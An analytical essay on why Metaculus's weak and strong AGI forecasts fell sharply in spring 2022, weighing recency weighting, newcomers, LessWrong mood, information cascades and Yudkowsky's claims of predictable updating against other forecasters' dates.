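There is good evidence that the weak question worked this way in 2022. In an older description of the rule, the weighted forecasts form a community distribution, which almost certainly means a weighted average like the one above. *Metaculus and medians*, a blog post about forecasts of that year's monkeypox outbreak, shows that Metaculus built a single combined distribution and reported its median as the headline number. The LessWrong user who reported the move to 2039 also applied the recency rule to the weak question, and nobody seems to have thought date questions were an exception.

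The weights rise steeply. The sum of the first $k$ weights is close to $2(\sqrt{k}-1)e^{\sqrt{k}}$, so with 354 forecasters the oldest 284 forecasts have a share of about

$$\frac{15.85\,e^{16.85}}{17.81\,e^{18.81}} \approx 0.125.$$

If the newest 70 forecasts all came from newcomers, then those newcomers, a fifth of the crowd, had about 87% of the weight. The newest 24 forecasts had about half the weight, and the single newest had 2.8%, ten times its share if all forecasts had counted equally.

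A simpler approximation shows how this depends on the size of the crowd. Since $\sqrt{n-k}$ is roughly $\sqrt{n} - k/(2\sqrt{n})$ when $k$ is small, the newest $k$ forecasts have a share of about

$$1 - e^{-k/(2\sqrt{n})}.$$

Metaculus's rule of thumb is that about $\sqrt{n}$ new or updated forecasts are enough to change the community prediction substantially, where $n$ is the number of forecasters. For 354 forecasters, that is 19 forecasts, which together carry around 40% of the weight.

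### Could newcomers have done it alone?

By the exact weights, the newest 14 of 298 forecasts had about 35% of the total. If the distribution held about 2% per year around 2043, as it did later in April, the probability of arrival by 2043 had to rise by about 8 percentage points to move the median from 2043 to 2039. If those 14 forecasts all came from people who joined that week, and existing forecasters kept their probability at 50%, the newcomers would have needed to average about 73%. That is quite believable for people who joined because the news had impressed them.

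The same calculation works for the whole fall to 2036, which corresponds to a rise from 50% to roughly 64% in the probability that a system would meet the criteria by October 2042. With 87% of the weight, 70 newcomers could have produced this rise with an average probability of only 66%. If every forecast had counted equally, they could not have produced it, because even if all 70 had been certain, the combined probability would have risen only to 60%.

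But these calculations assume that nobody in the existing crowd updated, and some people surely did. *Metaculus and medians* gives a comparison from the monkeypox question, where 203 people made 817 forecasts of the number of infections. That is about four each, so roughly three quarters of the forecasts were updates. The monkeypox outbreak was changing from week to week and AGI forecasters may update less often, but they would come back after important news.

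The table shows how quickly returning forecasters reduce the newcomers' share, if the two groups' forecasts are evenly mixed in time.

| Existing forecasters who updated | Newcomers' share of the weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| 35 | 64% |
| 70 | 49% |
| 140 | 33% |

The newcomers' share also depends on the order in which people joined and updated. It would be only about 11% if 70 existing forecasters all updated after the 70 newcomers had joined, and 87% if they all updated before. The count of forecasters is 354 in both cases, so we cannot use it to answer Halperin's question.

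The speed of the fall also can't show whether new or existing forecasters moved the median. When the median moved nine months earlier overnight on 19 April, the underlying change was only two or three percentage points. With a crowd of about 354, two new forecasts that put all their probability before the current median would have been enough. Those forecasts could have come from two newcomers to Metaculus, or from two people who had been forecasting since 2020 and had just read the PaLM paper.

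Recency weighting can also exaggerate a change among existing forecasters. Those who move to an earlier date after reading the news submit new forecasts, which get a high rank, while those unimpressed by the same news often do nothing, and their forecasts lose weight as others arrive. They can prevent this by re-entering the same forecast, which Metaculus calls reaffirming, but people have less reason to visit a question when their opinion hasn't changed. The median may therefore have overstated how far the typical forecaster moved.

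### The mood on LessWrong

Alexander doubted that the papers justified such a large fall and wondered whether mood had played a part. In *Mantic Monday 4/18/22*, he noted that LessWrong had influenced forecasters before. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had debated there how suddenly AI would advance, and their debate had moved a related Metaculus question by a few percent.

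Yudkowsky's pessimistic essay of early April was titled *MIRI Announces New Death With Dignity Strategy*. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. Alexander thought the essay added nothing really new about when AI would arrive, but that its emotional framing had hit people much harder than earlier warnings. He admitted to being one of the panicky ones. He wrote that many people who had been moderately alarmed a few months earlier were now very alarmed, and that he didn't know whether such a change moves forecasts.

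*[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) gives some idea of the mood. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that puts a lot of money and work into reducing AI risk.) The anonymous LessWrong post cited PaLM and other results from the previous week, and gave a more than 30% chance that AI systems would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. On 10 April the author withdrew the call for an alarm as rash, saying it had been an attempt to express exasperation at the news, but stood by the probabilities.

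The post spread quickly. The popular economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted it in *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022), and Leong, who attributed the fall in the median to recent papers, took his list of papers from the post. Much of the discussion around the forecast therefore went back to one person's alarmed reading of a week's research.

One commenter on the post suggested that the week was less remarkable than it looked, because laboratories tend to release results in clusters before major AI conferences. A forecaster who took such a cluster as a sign of faster progress would change their forecast too much. However, another commenter could find no matching conference date except the opening of submissions for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

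Not everyone on LessWrong was panicking, either. By 9 April, someone had publicly offered to bet against short timelines, and other users gave the offer 198 points. One commenter on the retracted post had put the probability of AGI within 2 to 15 years at 80% and said the latest news only confirmed this view. Someone like that could have changed mood without changing their forecast.

A change of mood can account for the strong question's fall in April, which PaLM and Chinchilla do little to explain, because people who had become more worried about AI in general might well move both dates. The size of the shift is harder to attribute to mood. The Yudkowsky and Christiano debate contained detailed arguments about the subject of a Metaculus question, and it moved that question by a few percent. The weak question's probability of resolution by 2042 rose by more than 20 points, so an essay that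 contained little new about dates would have had to move the forecast several times as far.

### Following the crowd

Alexander also worried about an information cascade, in which people change their opinions because others have. Each person who does so makes the case look stronger to the next, although hardly anyone has added new evidence. He thought LessWrong was vulnerable because it was insular and Yudkowsky was persuasive.

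The design of Metaculus could contribute to a cascade. By default, Metaculus sorts questions by activity, so one with many new forecasts or comments rises to the top of the homepage, where more people see it. In *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, the writer admits to updating when a question reaches the front page, usually toward the crowd. Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question first opens, so that the earliest forecasts don't influence later ones too much. But by 2022 the weak question had been open for two years, and everyone could see the median before choosing a date.

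Following the crowd doesn't have to produce an overreaction, though. Suppose the papers justify moving the date earlier by $s$ years, and forecasters settle on an average of their own date and the community's, with weight $d$ on the community. Once everybody has updated, the community's shift $S$ satisfies

$$S = (1-d)\,s + d\,S,$$

so $S = s$. Deference of this kind slows the median down but leaves it in the right place.

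The result is different if forecasters make their own adjustment for the papers and then treat the fall in the median as further evidence. If they add a fraction $g$ of the community's shift to their own, then

$$S = s + g\,S = \frac{s}{1-g}.$$

With $g$ at one half, papers that justify a five-year move produce a ten-year move, because the forecasters count the same news twice, once when they read it and again when they see that other people have read it.

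Before April, David Johnston's date was already earlier than the community's, so his deference to the community had probably kept it later than his own judgement suggested. After the median fell, deference would have pulled it earlier. If many forecasters behaved like him, deference partly produced the old median of 2042, and some of April's fall came from forecasters expressing opinions they had been holding back.

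He is also a clear example of an existing forecaster who changed his mind, but he moved after Gato, so his change is little evidence about the April fall. Deference makes Halperin's two possibilities hard to tell apart, even with full records. If newcomers lower the median and existing forecasters then follow it, the records will show existing forecasters moving to earlier dates even though newcomers started the shift.

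### In defence of newcomers and fast updates

Halperin thought that new forecasters with earlier dates were informative. Some of them may have worked in machine learning and joined Metaculus only when something happened that they understood well. The existing forecasters were not necessarily more accurate, since some of their forecasts may have dated from 2020 and nobody had yet been scored on the question. In early July, the site's top forecasters gave a date only a little later than the whole community's, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that inexperienced newcomers had made the median unreasonably early.

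Halperin added that in a real-money market, a move by old participants and a move by new ones would be equally informative. Newcomers to a market have to risk money on their opinions, and people who think they are wrong can profit by betting against them. Metaculus has a weaker version of this check. An existing forecaster who disagreed with the newcomers could submit a fresh forecast and get the top rank, but being more confident or better informed wouldn't give that forecast more weight. *Metaculus and medians* quotes a complaint that a random person's guess therefore counts as much as an expert's forecast. Another commenter replying to Leong pointed out that the weak question offered no financial reward and that forecasts on it could signal group membership. The commenter couldn't tell whether the newcomers had thought carefully or panicked.

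The weighting is meant to make the median respond quickly. Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024) explain in *Kairosis* that forecasts on Metaculus come in bursts, typically when relevant news appears, and that older forecasts don't take account of that news. The Metaculus rule was not extreme compared with one standard remedy, which is to keep only the newest 20% of forecasts. On the weak question, that would have been 71 of the 354 forecasts, so a wave of 70 newcomers could have had almost all the weight instead of 87%.

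Recency weighting also gave more accurate forecasts than equal weighting on about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions. Most such questions resolve within a few years, however, and a forecast made before an election campaign goes out of date much faster than one about technology in the 2040s. Recent forecasts therefore probably had a smaller advantage on the AGI questions.

Hassoun and colleagues propose a more selective rule, which discounts old forecasts most heavily when the distribution of new ones is different. It did better than the standard methods across 650 Metaculus problems. In their example, on whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019, forecasts shifted during a burst of activity in early August 2017. The rule gave later forecasts weights of at least 0.8 and earlier ones less than 0.25. But their data did not identify individual forecasters, and the method treats a change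 in the distribution as a sign of new information. It therefore could not have distinguished seventy excited newcomers to the weak question from seventy existing forecasters who had learned something.

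## The view that the shift was foreseeable and came late

Some people thought forecasters should have reached the spring 2022 dates years earlier. Yudkowsky was the most scornful. On 18 April, the day Alexander's newsletter reported the fall to 2033, he complained of spending his life watching others update slowly in "excruciatingly predictable directions", toward a position he had jumped to six years earlier. He wondered whether forecasters would give a saner answer if asked to predict what the Metaculus forecast would be in three more years. He did not update on 12 May, when the Gato paper came out, and wrote that other people needed strange inputs to reach conclusions they could have worked out without any.

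Yudkowsky made two claims, either of which could be true without the other. He said that the papers contained nothing new for anyone who had thought the matter through, and that an outsider could predict which way the crowd's forecast would move next.

### Was there any news in the papers?

Zack Davis, a LessWrong user who disliked the sneering, suggested a sympathetic reading of it in the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. On his reading, Yudkowsky concluded that deep learning works after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, while Metaculus forecasters reached that conclusion only in 2022, after DALL-E 2, PaLM and Gato.

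Some of the evidence supports this view. Models had passed the WinoGrande threshold in 2021, and skilled forecasters had badly underestimated progress on MMLU even before Chinchilla. But Chinchilla did report something new, because its training rule contradicted the one most laboratories had been following, and nobody could have deduced that from AlphaGo. Someone who already expected researchers to keep finding large gains in training efficiency might still have left their forecast unchanged, since they would have learned only which gain came next.

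In the same thread, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who went on to lead the AI Futures Project, argued more narrowly that Metaculus should have updated earlier because Gato only combined components that other people had published in the previous few years. His description of Gato is fair, but the weak median had already fallen by ten years when Gato came out, so his point applies at most to the final three-year drop. It also doesn't fully answer David Johnston, who doubted whether anyone would bother to combine the components. DeepMind had already published both game-playing programs and language models, so a forecaster in 2021 could have considered a combination fairly likely, but not certain.

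Kokotajlo was also more modest than Yudkowsky. He believed that his own AGI forecasts were better than the typical one on Metaculus, but he thought it reasonable for outsiders to defer to Metaculus over himself or Yudkowsky. The site's record on AI weakens the case for deferring. *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* reports an average Brier score (the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better) of 0.126 across all yes-or-no questions but 0.237 in the artificial intelligence category. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The questions in that category may have been harder, and the site files other AI questions under different categories, but it was still not absurd to think that the crowd was wrong about AI.

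### Credit for a forecast nobody wrote down

Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky had no forecast to take credit for. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* compares him to a financial pundit who keeps warning of trouble, declines to say when, and claims to have been right every time the market falls. For a track record, Jotto999 wanted numerical forecasts that were registered in advance, clear enough to resolve, and numerous enough to rule out luck.

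Yudkowsky had said he avoided numbers because he feared that his stated probabilities would be stupider than his intuitions, and because he thought AGI dates were bad for people's mental health. He had conceded only that his behaviour seemed to imply a median "well before 2050". Jotto999 answered that practice improves stated probabilities, and that an uncertain person can submit a very wide distribution.

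Yudkowsky's remark about 2050 is the closest he came to a prediction before the forecasts fell. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of his at MIRI, dated it to December 2021 and thought it deserved a small amount of credit. "Well before 2050" hardly differed from the weak question's median, which was somewhere between 2042 and 2047 that winter, but it was clearly earlier than the strong question's median, which was in the 2050s. The strong question is the fairer comparison, because Yudkowsky's idea of AGI was much more demanding than the weak question's four tests.

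Yudkowsky joined the thread and claimed a successful advance prediction, "if something of a meta one". He wrote that his April remark about the next three years had implied that Metaculus would move again, and that by 12 May it had moved as far again in the same direction. In the surviving readings of the weak question, the second move is three or four years rather than five, but none of these readings is from the days around 12 May. Eli Tyre, another commenter, replied that if the median had stayed put, Yudkowsky could have said that he was only asking a question, and everyone would have forgotten it.

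A deeper problem with taking credit when a crowd moves toward you is that, as Jotto999 pointed out, a forecast is about the date on which the criteria are met, and nobody knew that date in May 2022. Lewis (2023) gives an example in *Rational predictions often update predictably* of how badly the crowd's movement can mislead. A well-calibrated crowd puts 90% on each of ten events, and an overconfident outsider puts 99% on each. Nine of the events happen. In those nine cases the crowd drifts up toward the outsider, who seems to have been ahead of it every time. Yet the outsider has the worse Brier score, because the penalty for the one miss outweighs the nine small gains.

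Yudkowsky did put a number on one relevant bet. He gave AI a 16% chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Paul Christiano gave it 8%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given that result twice the probability Christiano did, which is modest evidence that he had a better sense of the pace of progress. But it is only one result, and both men had thought it unlikely.

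### What a coherent forecaster can expect

Yudkowsky's complaint about predictable moves depends on a piece of probability theory, and he overstated it. Let $A$ be a fixed event, such as the weak question resolving by the end of 2035, and let $p_t$ be the probability that a forecaster gives it using the information $I_t$ available at time $t$. If the forecaster is coherent, meaning that their probabilities fit together without contradiction, then

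$$E[\,p_{t+1} \mid I_t\,] = p_t.$$

A forecaster's expected change in their own forecast should be zero. If a forecaster says 40% today but thinks tomorrow's figure is equally likely to be 40% or 50%, the average is 45%, so the forecaster should already be saying 45%.

This rule constrains only the average change. Lewis explains why steps up and down need not be equally likely, although Yudkowsky's statement that a sane person's beliefs follow a random walk suggests that they are. A forecaster can expect many small moves in one direction as long as rare, large moves in the other direction balance them. A comment on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* illustrates this with a ten-sided die rolled once a day for ten days. The chance of at least one zero starts at 65%. If no zero appears, it drops to 61%, then 57%, then 52%, and eventually to 0%. On the first day there is a 90% chance that the figure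 will fall by four points and a 10% chance that it will rise by 35, so the expected change is still zero.

AGI forecasts should behave somewhat like this. Quiet months lower the chance of arrival by any given year, and an occasional breakthrough raises it a lot. The weak question's median rose slowly during 2021 and fell suddenly in 2022, which fits this pattern, although quiet months can explain only about one of the fifteen years by which it rose.

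Even the rule about averages doesn't have to hold for the median date. Suppose a forecaster thinks only two dates are possible, 2030 with a probability of 45% and 2045 with 55%. The median is 2045. If news raises the probability of 2030 by six points, to 51%, the median falls by fifteen years. The mean date, which does follow the rule, falls by only eleven months, from early 2038 to early 2037.

Now suppose this forecaster is waiting for a research result. They think it has an 80% chance of raising the probability of 2030 to 51%, and a 20% chance of lowering it to 21%. The average is

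$$0.8 \times 51\% + 0.2 \times 21\% = 45\%,$$

so the forecaster is perfectly coherent. Yet they expect, with 80% confidence, that their median is about to fall by fifteen years, and they see no chance that it will rise. They should not move the median in advance, because 2030 is still the less likely date. So an outsider could have correctly predicted falls in the Metaculus median without anyone on Metaculus having made a mistake.

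To fault the crowd, one would have to show that its probabilities for fixed events drifted in a predictable direction. We can roughly check this for one event, the weak question resolving by early 2032. Forecasters gave this about 50% in November 2020, clearly less in October 2021, when the median was 2047, and 50% again on 21 April 2022. By December 2024 they gave it more than 75%, since the upper quartile on Anthony's question was then October 2029. The probability has risen a great deal since 2021, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But someone who in November 2020 expected it to rise would have been wrong for at least a year.

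*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested about 1,000 yes-or-no questions for predictable drift by checking whether a rise in the forecast one day made a rise the next day more likely. On most questions it made a fall more likely, apparently because a few stray forecasts had pushed the number up and others then corrected it. The questions with the most forecasters showed a slight tendency to keep moving in the same direction for a day, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1, and none over two days. This is good evidence against sluggishness from day to day, but a crowd could pass this test and still be years late to recognize a slow trend like the growth of language models.

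### How often should a median move five years?

The commenter artifex thought that Yudkowsky's prediction would have been unimpressive even if he had stated it clearly, because a large move in either direction is easy to predict when a number is volatile. As an illustration, artifex gave an 80% chance that the median on "the general AI question" would shorten by five years at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would lengthen by five years at some point in that period. Both happened. The median rose by seven years between July and September 2022, and later came back to March 2038.

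These percentages sound too high to be coherent, but they can be checked against a simple limit. Suppose a forecaster gives an event probability $\pi$ today and thinks there is a chance $h$ of someday rating it at 50% or more. A coherent forecaster who reaches 50% must expect the event to happen in half of those cases, so $\pi$ is at least $h/2$, and

$$h \le 2\pi.$$

If the strong question's median fell five years from its April level of 2045, the probability of arrival by 2040 would reach 50%. Given the quartiles of 20 April, that probability was about 40%, so a coherent forecaster could put the chance of such a fall at about 80% at most. By the same reasoning, the limit for a five-year rise was about 89%. Both of artifex's numbers are just below these limits. They are still too high to be explained by news alone, because a forecaster would rarely be near either limit, let alone both within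 three years. But artifex was counting a move between any two dates, and much of the movement in a Metaculus median is noise.

By the same limit, Yudkowsky deserves a little more credit than artifex gave him. In December 2024, near the end of his three years, the weak question's median was 11 December 2026. On 20 April 2022 forecasters had put the chance of arrival by that date at between 25% and 30%, so a coherent crowd could have given at most a 60% chance to a fall that large. The fall he implied did happen, and it was larger than the crowd should have taken for granted. But he had not said how large it would be, and he could also have claimed success after a much smaller one.

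artifex readily agreed that Metaculus was full of inconsistencies, including medians on different questions that contradicted each other and changes over time that anyone could see coming. The explanation was that nearly all the forecasters were unpaid volunteers with thousands of questions to choose from. Only 601 people had earned more than 1,000 points on the site. One of the two people with exactly 1,000 had forecast on just six questions, which artifex thought would take less than an hour. Finding an error in the AGI median therefore showed little about who was the better forecaster.

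In *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, a discussion of careers advice, one participant was puzzled that Metaculus put eleven years between weak and strong AGI but only about ten months between the first AGI and superintelligence, which ought to be able to build a model car. Another replied that people had pointed this out at least twice and forecasters still hadn't corrected the numbers. The two gaps are now much closer in length. On the latest Metaculus listing, the weak and strong medians are 38 months apart, and the median wait from weak AGI to superintelligence is 28 months. Only 357 people have forecast that wait, compared with about 1,800 on the weak question.

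### What Metaculus rewarded

The scoring system gave people little reason to fix such errors. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* says that until late 2023 the site's main score was a points total, which rewarded forecasters both for beating an impartial baseline and for beating each other. The points came from the logarithmic score, which for a question about a date is $\ln f(x)$, where $x$ is the date on which the question resolves and $f(x)$ is the probability density the forecaster had placed on that date. The score is "proper", which means that forecasters get the best result on average by reporting what they really believe, so nobody could gain by pretending to expect AGI later than they did.

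The weakness was in how much a better forecast was worth, and when. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole life of a question, and if the question resolves early, it fills the remaining time up to the scheduled closing date with zeros. This stops people from gaming questions that can resolve early in only one direction. According to its Metaculus page, the strong question opened on 23 August 2020 and closes on 24 December 2199. If it resolved at the end of 2030, about 94% of the average would consist of zeros. A forecaster who saw the spring shift coming and moved two months before everyone else would have had a better forecast for two months out of 2,152, or less than a thousandth of the question's life. (The site describes these rules for its current scores, and the 2022 points may have treated early resolution differently. Under either version, nobody would receive anything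 until the question resolved.)

A points total also rewards forecasting on many questions more than returning to a few. Jotto999 had forecast on 1,114 questions, most of them with very little effort and no later updates. This approach is sensible, but it leaves many old forecasts in the record.

Forecasters on the AGI questions earned nothing for foreseeing the crowd's next move, so a predictable drift could persist even if many of them had noticed it. In a market, traders who expected the date to fall could have bet on an earlier date and cashed out after the fall, and their trades would have made the date fall sooner.

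Metaculus did have one question that rewarded this kind of foresight, in which participants predicted what date top forecasters would give on 1 July 2022. It was close to what Yudkowsky had asked for. But when it closed, eight days after his remark, its median was about three years later than the date the weak question had already reached, and about five years later than the eventual answer. Either the participants had stopped paying attention or the rest of the fall in the forecast date was harder to predict than he thought.

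### Following the trend to its end

If the medians were moving in a predictable direction, the obvious way to get ahead of them was to extend the trend. A reader did this in the comments on Leong's March 2023 post, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, using code by the machine-learning researcher Rylan Schaeffer. The code fitted a straight line to the strong question's median over time and found the point where the predicted date would meet the calendar. If the line is at date $M_0$ at time $t_0$ and falls by $b$ years per year, they meet at

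$$t^* = t_0 + \frac{M_0 - t_0}{1+b}.$$

Each year, the wait shrinks by $b$ years because the forecast date moves earlier, and by one more year because time passes. With all the data, $b$ was 5.5 and the lines met on 9 October 2025, while with only the data from 2022 onward, $b$ was 16 and they met on 31 October 2023. The question was still open after both dates had passed.

Neither line described the data well. The first line's slope and end point imply a median of about late 2039 for March 2023, but the actual median was roughly 2033. The second line fitted the latest forecasts, but its slope came mostly from the one large fall in spring 2022, which it treated as a steady decline that lasted fifteen months and was still going on. A commenter warned that the choice of model can decide the conclusion in advance. Even downloading the data again had moved the first line's end point by four months.

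By coincidence, the first line was fairly close to the real median for a while. In February 2025 the line was at about mid-2029, and the median was April 2030. The median then moved later. It was June 2033 by the end of October 2025, three weeks after the line's end point, and still April 2033 the following February, according to a copy of the question page kept by Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk. It did not return to 2030 until later in 2026.

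In *Alex Lawsen on forecasting AI progress*, an interview about the spring shift, Lawsen explains why it is a mistake to treat several updates in one direction as a reason to jump further. Someone who expects enormous progress must count each uneventful week as strong evidence against it. A forecaster who had made that jump in spring 2023 would have had to start moving their date later almost immediately.

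Both trend lines failed, which refutes the idea that the median's past speed could predict when AGI would arrive. Their failure doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who had predicted a direction and refused to name a year. Nor does it show that the strong question's old median of 2057 was reasonable, since a system could qualify in 2028, and then both that median and the trend lines would be far off. The fact that the question is still open isn't good evidence that AI progress slowed after 2022, since the model car requirement alone could be keeping it from resolving.

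## Comparisons that separate the explanations

The four explanations for the spring shift toward earlier dates imply different patterns in other forecasts. If the papers changed people's forecasts by showing progress toward the written criteria, the strong question should have moved less than the weak one, because language models do little to help assemble a model car. If people had simply become more alarmed about AI, both questions should have moved by similar amounts. Forecasts on single criteria could show which tests people had changed their minds about. Forecasts by other groups could show whether people outside Metaculus and LessWrong had also changed their views.

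### The weak and strong questions

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a June 2023 magazine essay, Alexander writes that forecasts on the two questions "more or less moved together", and he takes this as a sign that they reflect general AI progress and not a specific bundle of tasks. But a change in forecasters' mood would also move them together, and so would shared criteria, since both questions include a Turing test and a single-system clause. The size of each fall is more informative, though which forecast fell further depends on the measure.

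| Measure | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the median, March to 31 October 2022 | 14 years | 17 years |
| Reduction in the expected wait, same period | 72% | 50% |
| Rise in probability, March to 20 April | 21 to 22 points | 14 points |
| Rise in probability, 20 April to 31 October | about 15 points | about 10 points |

(The October medians, 2028 and 2040, are known only to the year, so these figures assume the middle of each. The probabilities are for the date of the earlier median in the third row and of the later median in the fourth, using the April quartiles.)

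The median on the strong question fell by at least as many years as the median on the weak one, which supports the mood explanation. The percentage reduction in the wait until the forecast date supports the criteria explanation. If alarm had shortened both waits by 72%, the strong median would have been about 2032 by the end of October, rather than 2040.

Probability is the fairest measure because forecasters enter probabilities and Metaculus averages them. By that measure, the forecast on the strong question moved about two thirds as far as the forecast on the weak one, both before and after 20 April. We would expect the strong question to move less if forecasters read the criteria carefully, but the difference is modest and the strong question's median was noisy.

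A two-thirds response is also compatible with forecasters who thought the papers irrelevant to the car. Let $c$ be the chance that a system meeting the strong question's other criteria by mid-2057 could also build the car by then. If the papers left $c$ unchanged, it must have been at least as large as the final joint probability:

$$c \ge 0.64.$$

So forecasters would have needed to give the car at least a 64% chance over 35 years, which isn't an extreme opinion.

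Alarm also doesn't have to move the forecasts on both questions equally. In the comments on Barnett and Besiroglu's *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (April 2022), the person who wrote the retracted "fire alarm" post imagined a dangerous system that was extremely good at software engineering but modeled the physical world little better than existing systems did. Such a system might be unable to drive a car or handle objects. Someone who shared his fears could have changed their forecast on the weak question a lot without changing their forecast on the strong one.

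Later in the year the two medians moved in opposite directions, which a single change of mood can't explain. The strong median rose by seven years between July and September and was still later at the end of October than in July, while the weak median fell further.

### Research papers and public excitement

The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 also test the mood explanation. PaLM and Gato attracted far less public attention, yet Alexander notes that the weak median plummeted in spring 2022 and that neither later release affected it much.

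He is right about the first days after ChatGPT's release. The median moved by 14 months at most between 31 October and 9 December, nine days after the release. But by the following March, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* put weak AGI a little over two years away. The expected wait had more than halved since December, about as large a proportional change as in April 2022. The change looks small on a chart of dates because the wait was already shorter, so a similar proportional drop removed fewer years.

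Some forecasters explained their April changes in comments that Alexander quotes. One, TryingToPredictFuture, wrote that PaLM showed Google could now turn money into better results on any language benchmark by adding more chips, without a theoretical breakthrough. Another argument was that the results were predictable but still removed uncertainty, because earlier papers had only suggested that the scaling trend would continue. These reasons concern the technology and would apply to the text criteria on both questions. People who defend a forecast in public may be more thoughtful than those who submit one without comment.

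TemetNosce, one of the site's top 100 forecasters, thought the crowd had been "wildly out of line" with progress before the forecast dates fell. If Metaculus forecasters were generally slow to appreciate AI progress, they should also have underestimated it on shorter questions. But they overestimated it on 41 resolved yes-or-no questions about whether some AI development would happen by a given date. Their forecasts implied that 17 or 18 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. If the questions had been independent and the forecasts accurate, the chance of 11 or fewer would have been only about 2.5%. The questions weren't independent, and half of them covered 77 days or less, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts for the 2040s, but they do count against the idea that the crowd always underestimated AI progress.

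### Questions about single criteria

Separate forecasts for each test would distinguish these explanations much better than the combined medians do. If forecasters were following the criteria, PaLM should have shifted a Turing test forecast in April but not a Montezuma's Revenge forecast. Gato showed that one system could combine several skills, so it could have shifted the forecast for the weak AGI question in May without shifting the forecast for either test. If forecasters were reacting to general alarm, all of these forecasts should have shifted at once.

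Metaculus hosted several such questions, but none has a known pair of readings from before and after the papers.

| Subject of the question | Period open | Forecasters | Forecast | Problem for this comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score in a Winograd contest | June 2018 to May 2020 | 77 | 88.7 | Closed two years too early |
| Highest score in Montezuma's Revenge | February to April 2021 | 35 | 1.08 million | Closed a year too early |
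| Montezuma's Revenge learned in under 30 minutes | From January 2021 | 61 | 28 February 2026 | No known spring reading |
| Loebner silver medal | From September 2021 | 5 | July 2031 | Too few forecasters |
| "Silver" Turing test passed by 2026 | Opening date unknown | 791 | 60% | No known spring reading |
| Long, adversarial Turing test | From July 2022 | 175 | 10 May 2029 | Opened too late |

The Winograd question, Anthony's *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2018), resolved as ambiguous. Its forecast was already a little behind the research, because several fine-tuned systems had passed 90% on the original schemas by 2019, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

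Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) also resolved as ambiguous. It had five participants, so one new forecast could have changed its median by years.

The most useful question for comparison is Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, because it had the most forecasters and concerned the criterion that the April fall mainly depends on. Metaculus keeps past community predictions for each question, so if this one was open that spring, anyone with access to the data could check whether the probability rose after PaLM.

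The game question, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), would be the best control, since neither April paper involved a game. Its time limit is 30 minutes, compared with 100 hours for the weak question. Even so, its median of February 2026 is earlier than any median recorded for the weak question since December 2024. Its forecasters evidently didn't expect learning speed in this game to be what kept the weak question from resolving.

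In Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020), 41 forecasters gave a median wait of 1.3 years between that test and AGI. This suggests they saw the Turing test as close to the last obstacle, in which case a forecaster's AGI date would depend largely on when they expected AI to converse well enough to pass it.

### Other people who forecast in 2022

Other groups made forecasts in 2022 after seeing the same papers, or at least having the chance to. Their dates were mostly much later.

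| Group | Number | Date | Event forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak question | not recorded that day | 31 October | Four modest tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus, strong question | about 315 in November | 31 October | Four harder tests | 2040 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 32 to 34 | 31 October | Four tests from both questions | 2060 |
| Tournament experts | 23 to 24 | 31 October | Same as superforecasters | 2046 |
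| AI researchers | about 740 | June to August | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2050s |

#### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament for four months, with 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions) and 89 experts. Hadshar gives the wording of its "advanced AI" question, which required one unified system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, do well on APPS interview problems, and learn Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours. These criteria are nearly the same as the strong question's, except that Montezuma's Revenge, the game from the weak question, replaces the model car task.

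Hadshar ranks the criteria between those of the two Metaculus questions. If that is right, a Metaculus crowd would have given a date between 2028 and 2040. The superforecasters' date was at least 20 years after the end of that range. The experts' median was 2046, six years after it, and the nine AI specialists among them had the same median.

These participants were rewarded for accuracy and good arguments, and they discussed their forecasts in teams. They knew about the developments that had impressed Metaculus forecasters. Some pointed to Gato in response to the claim that generalisation is hard, while others cited the Metaculus forecasters' optimism about AI as a reason for later dates. So the papers didn't make a date around 2030 obvious to everyone who considered similar criteria.

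But the tournament began after the papers had appeared, so it measures how much forecasters disagreed about the date, not how far the papers moved their forecasts. The superforecasters might already have said 2080 in March. Their record also came mainly from short-term questions about politics and economics. After discussion, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates narrowed by 38%, while the AI specialists' spread widened by 35%.

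The tournament has more to say about whether test dates are dates for general intelligence. In a survey after it ended, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance by 2070 of AGI, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. Those who answered had given the four tests a 50% chance by 2060. Treating these medians as one person's opinion, with $C$ for the tests being passed by 2060 and $G$ for AGI by 2070,

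$$P(G \mid C) \le \frac{0.13}{0.50} = 26\%.$$

They evidently thought a system could pass all four tests and still be far from AGI, as Ryan Carey had argued about the weak question. But the follow-up survey didn't reward accuracy, and its answers weren't entirely consistent. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072.

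#### The survey of AI researchers

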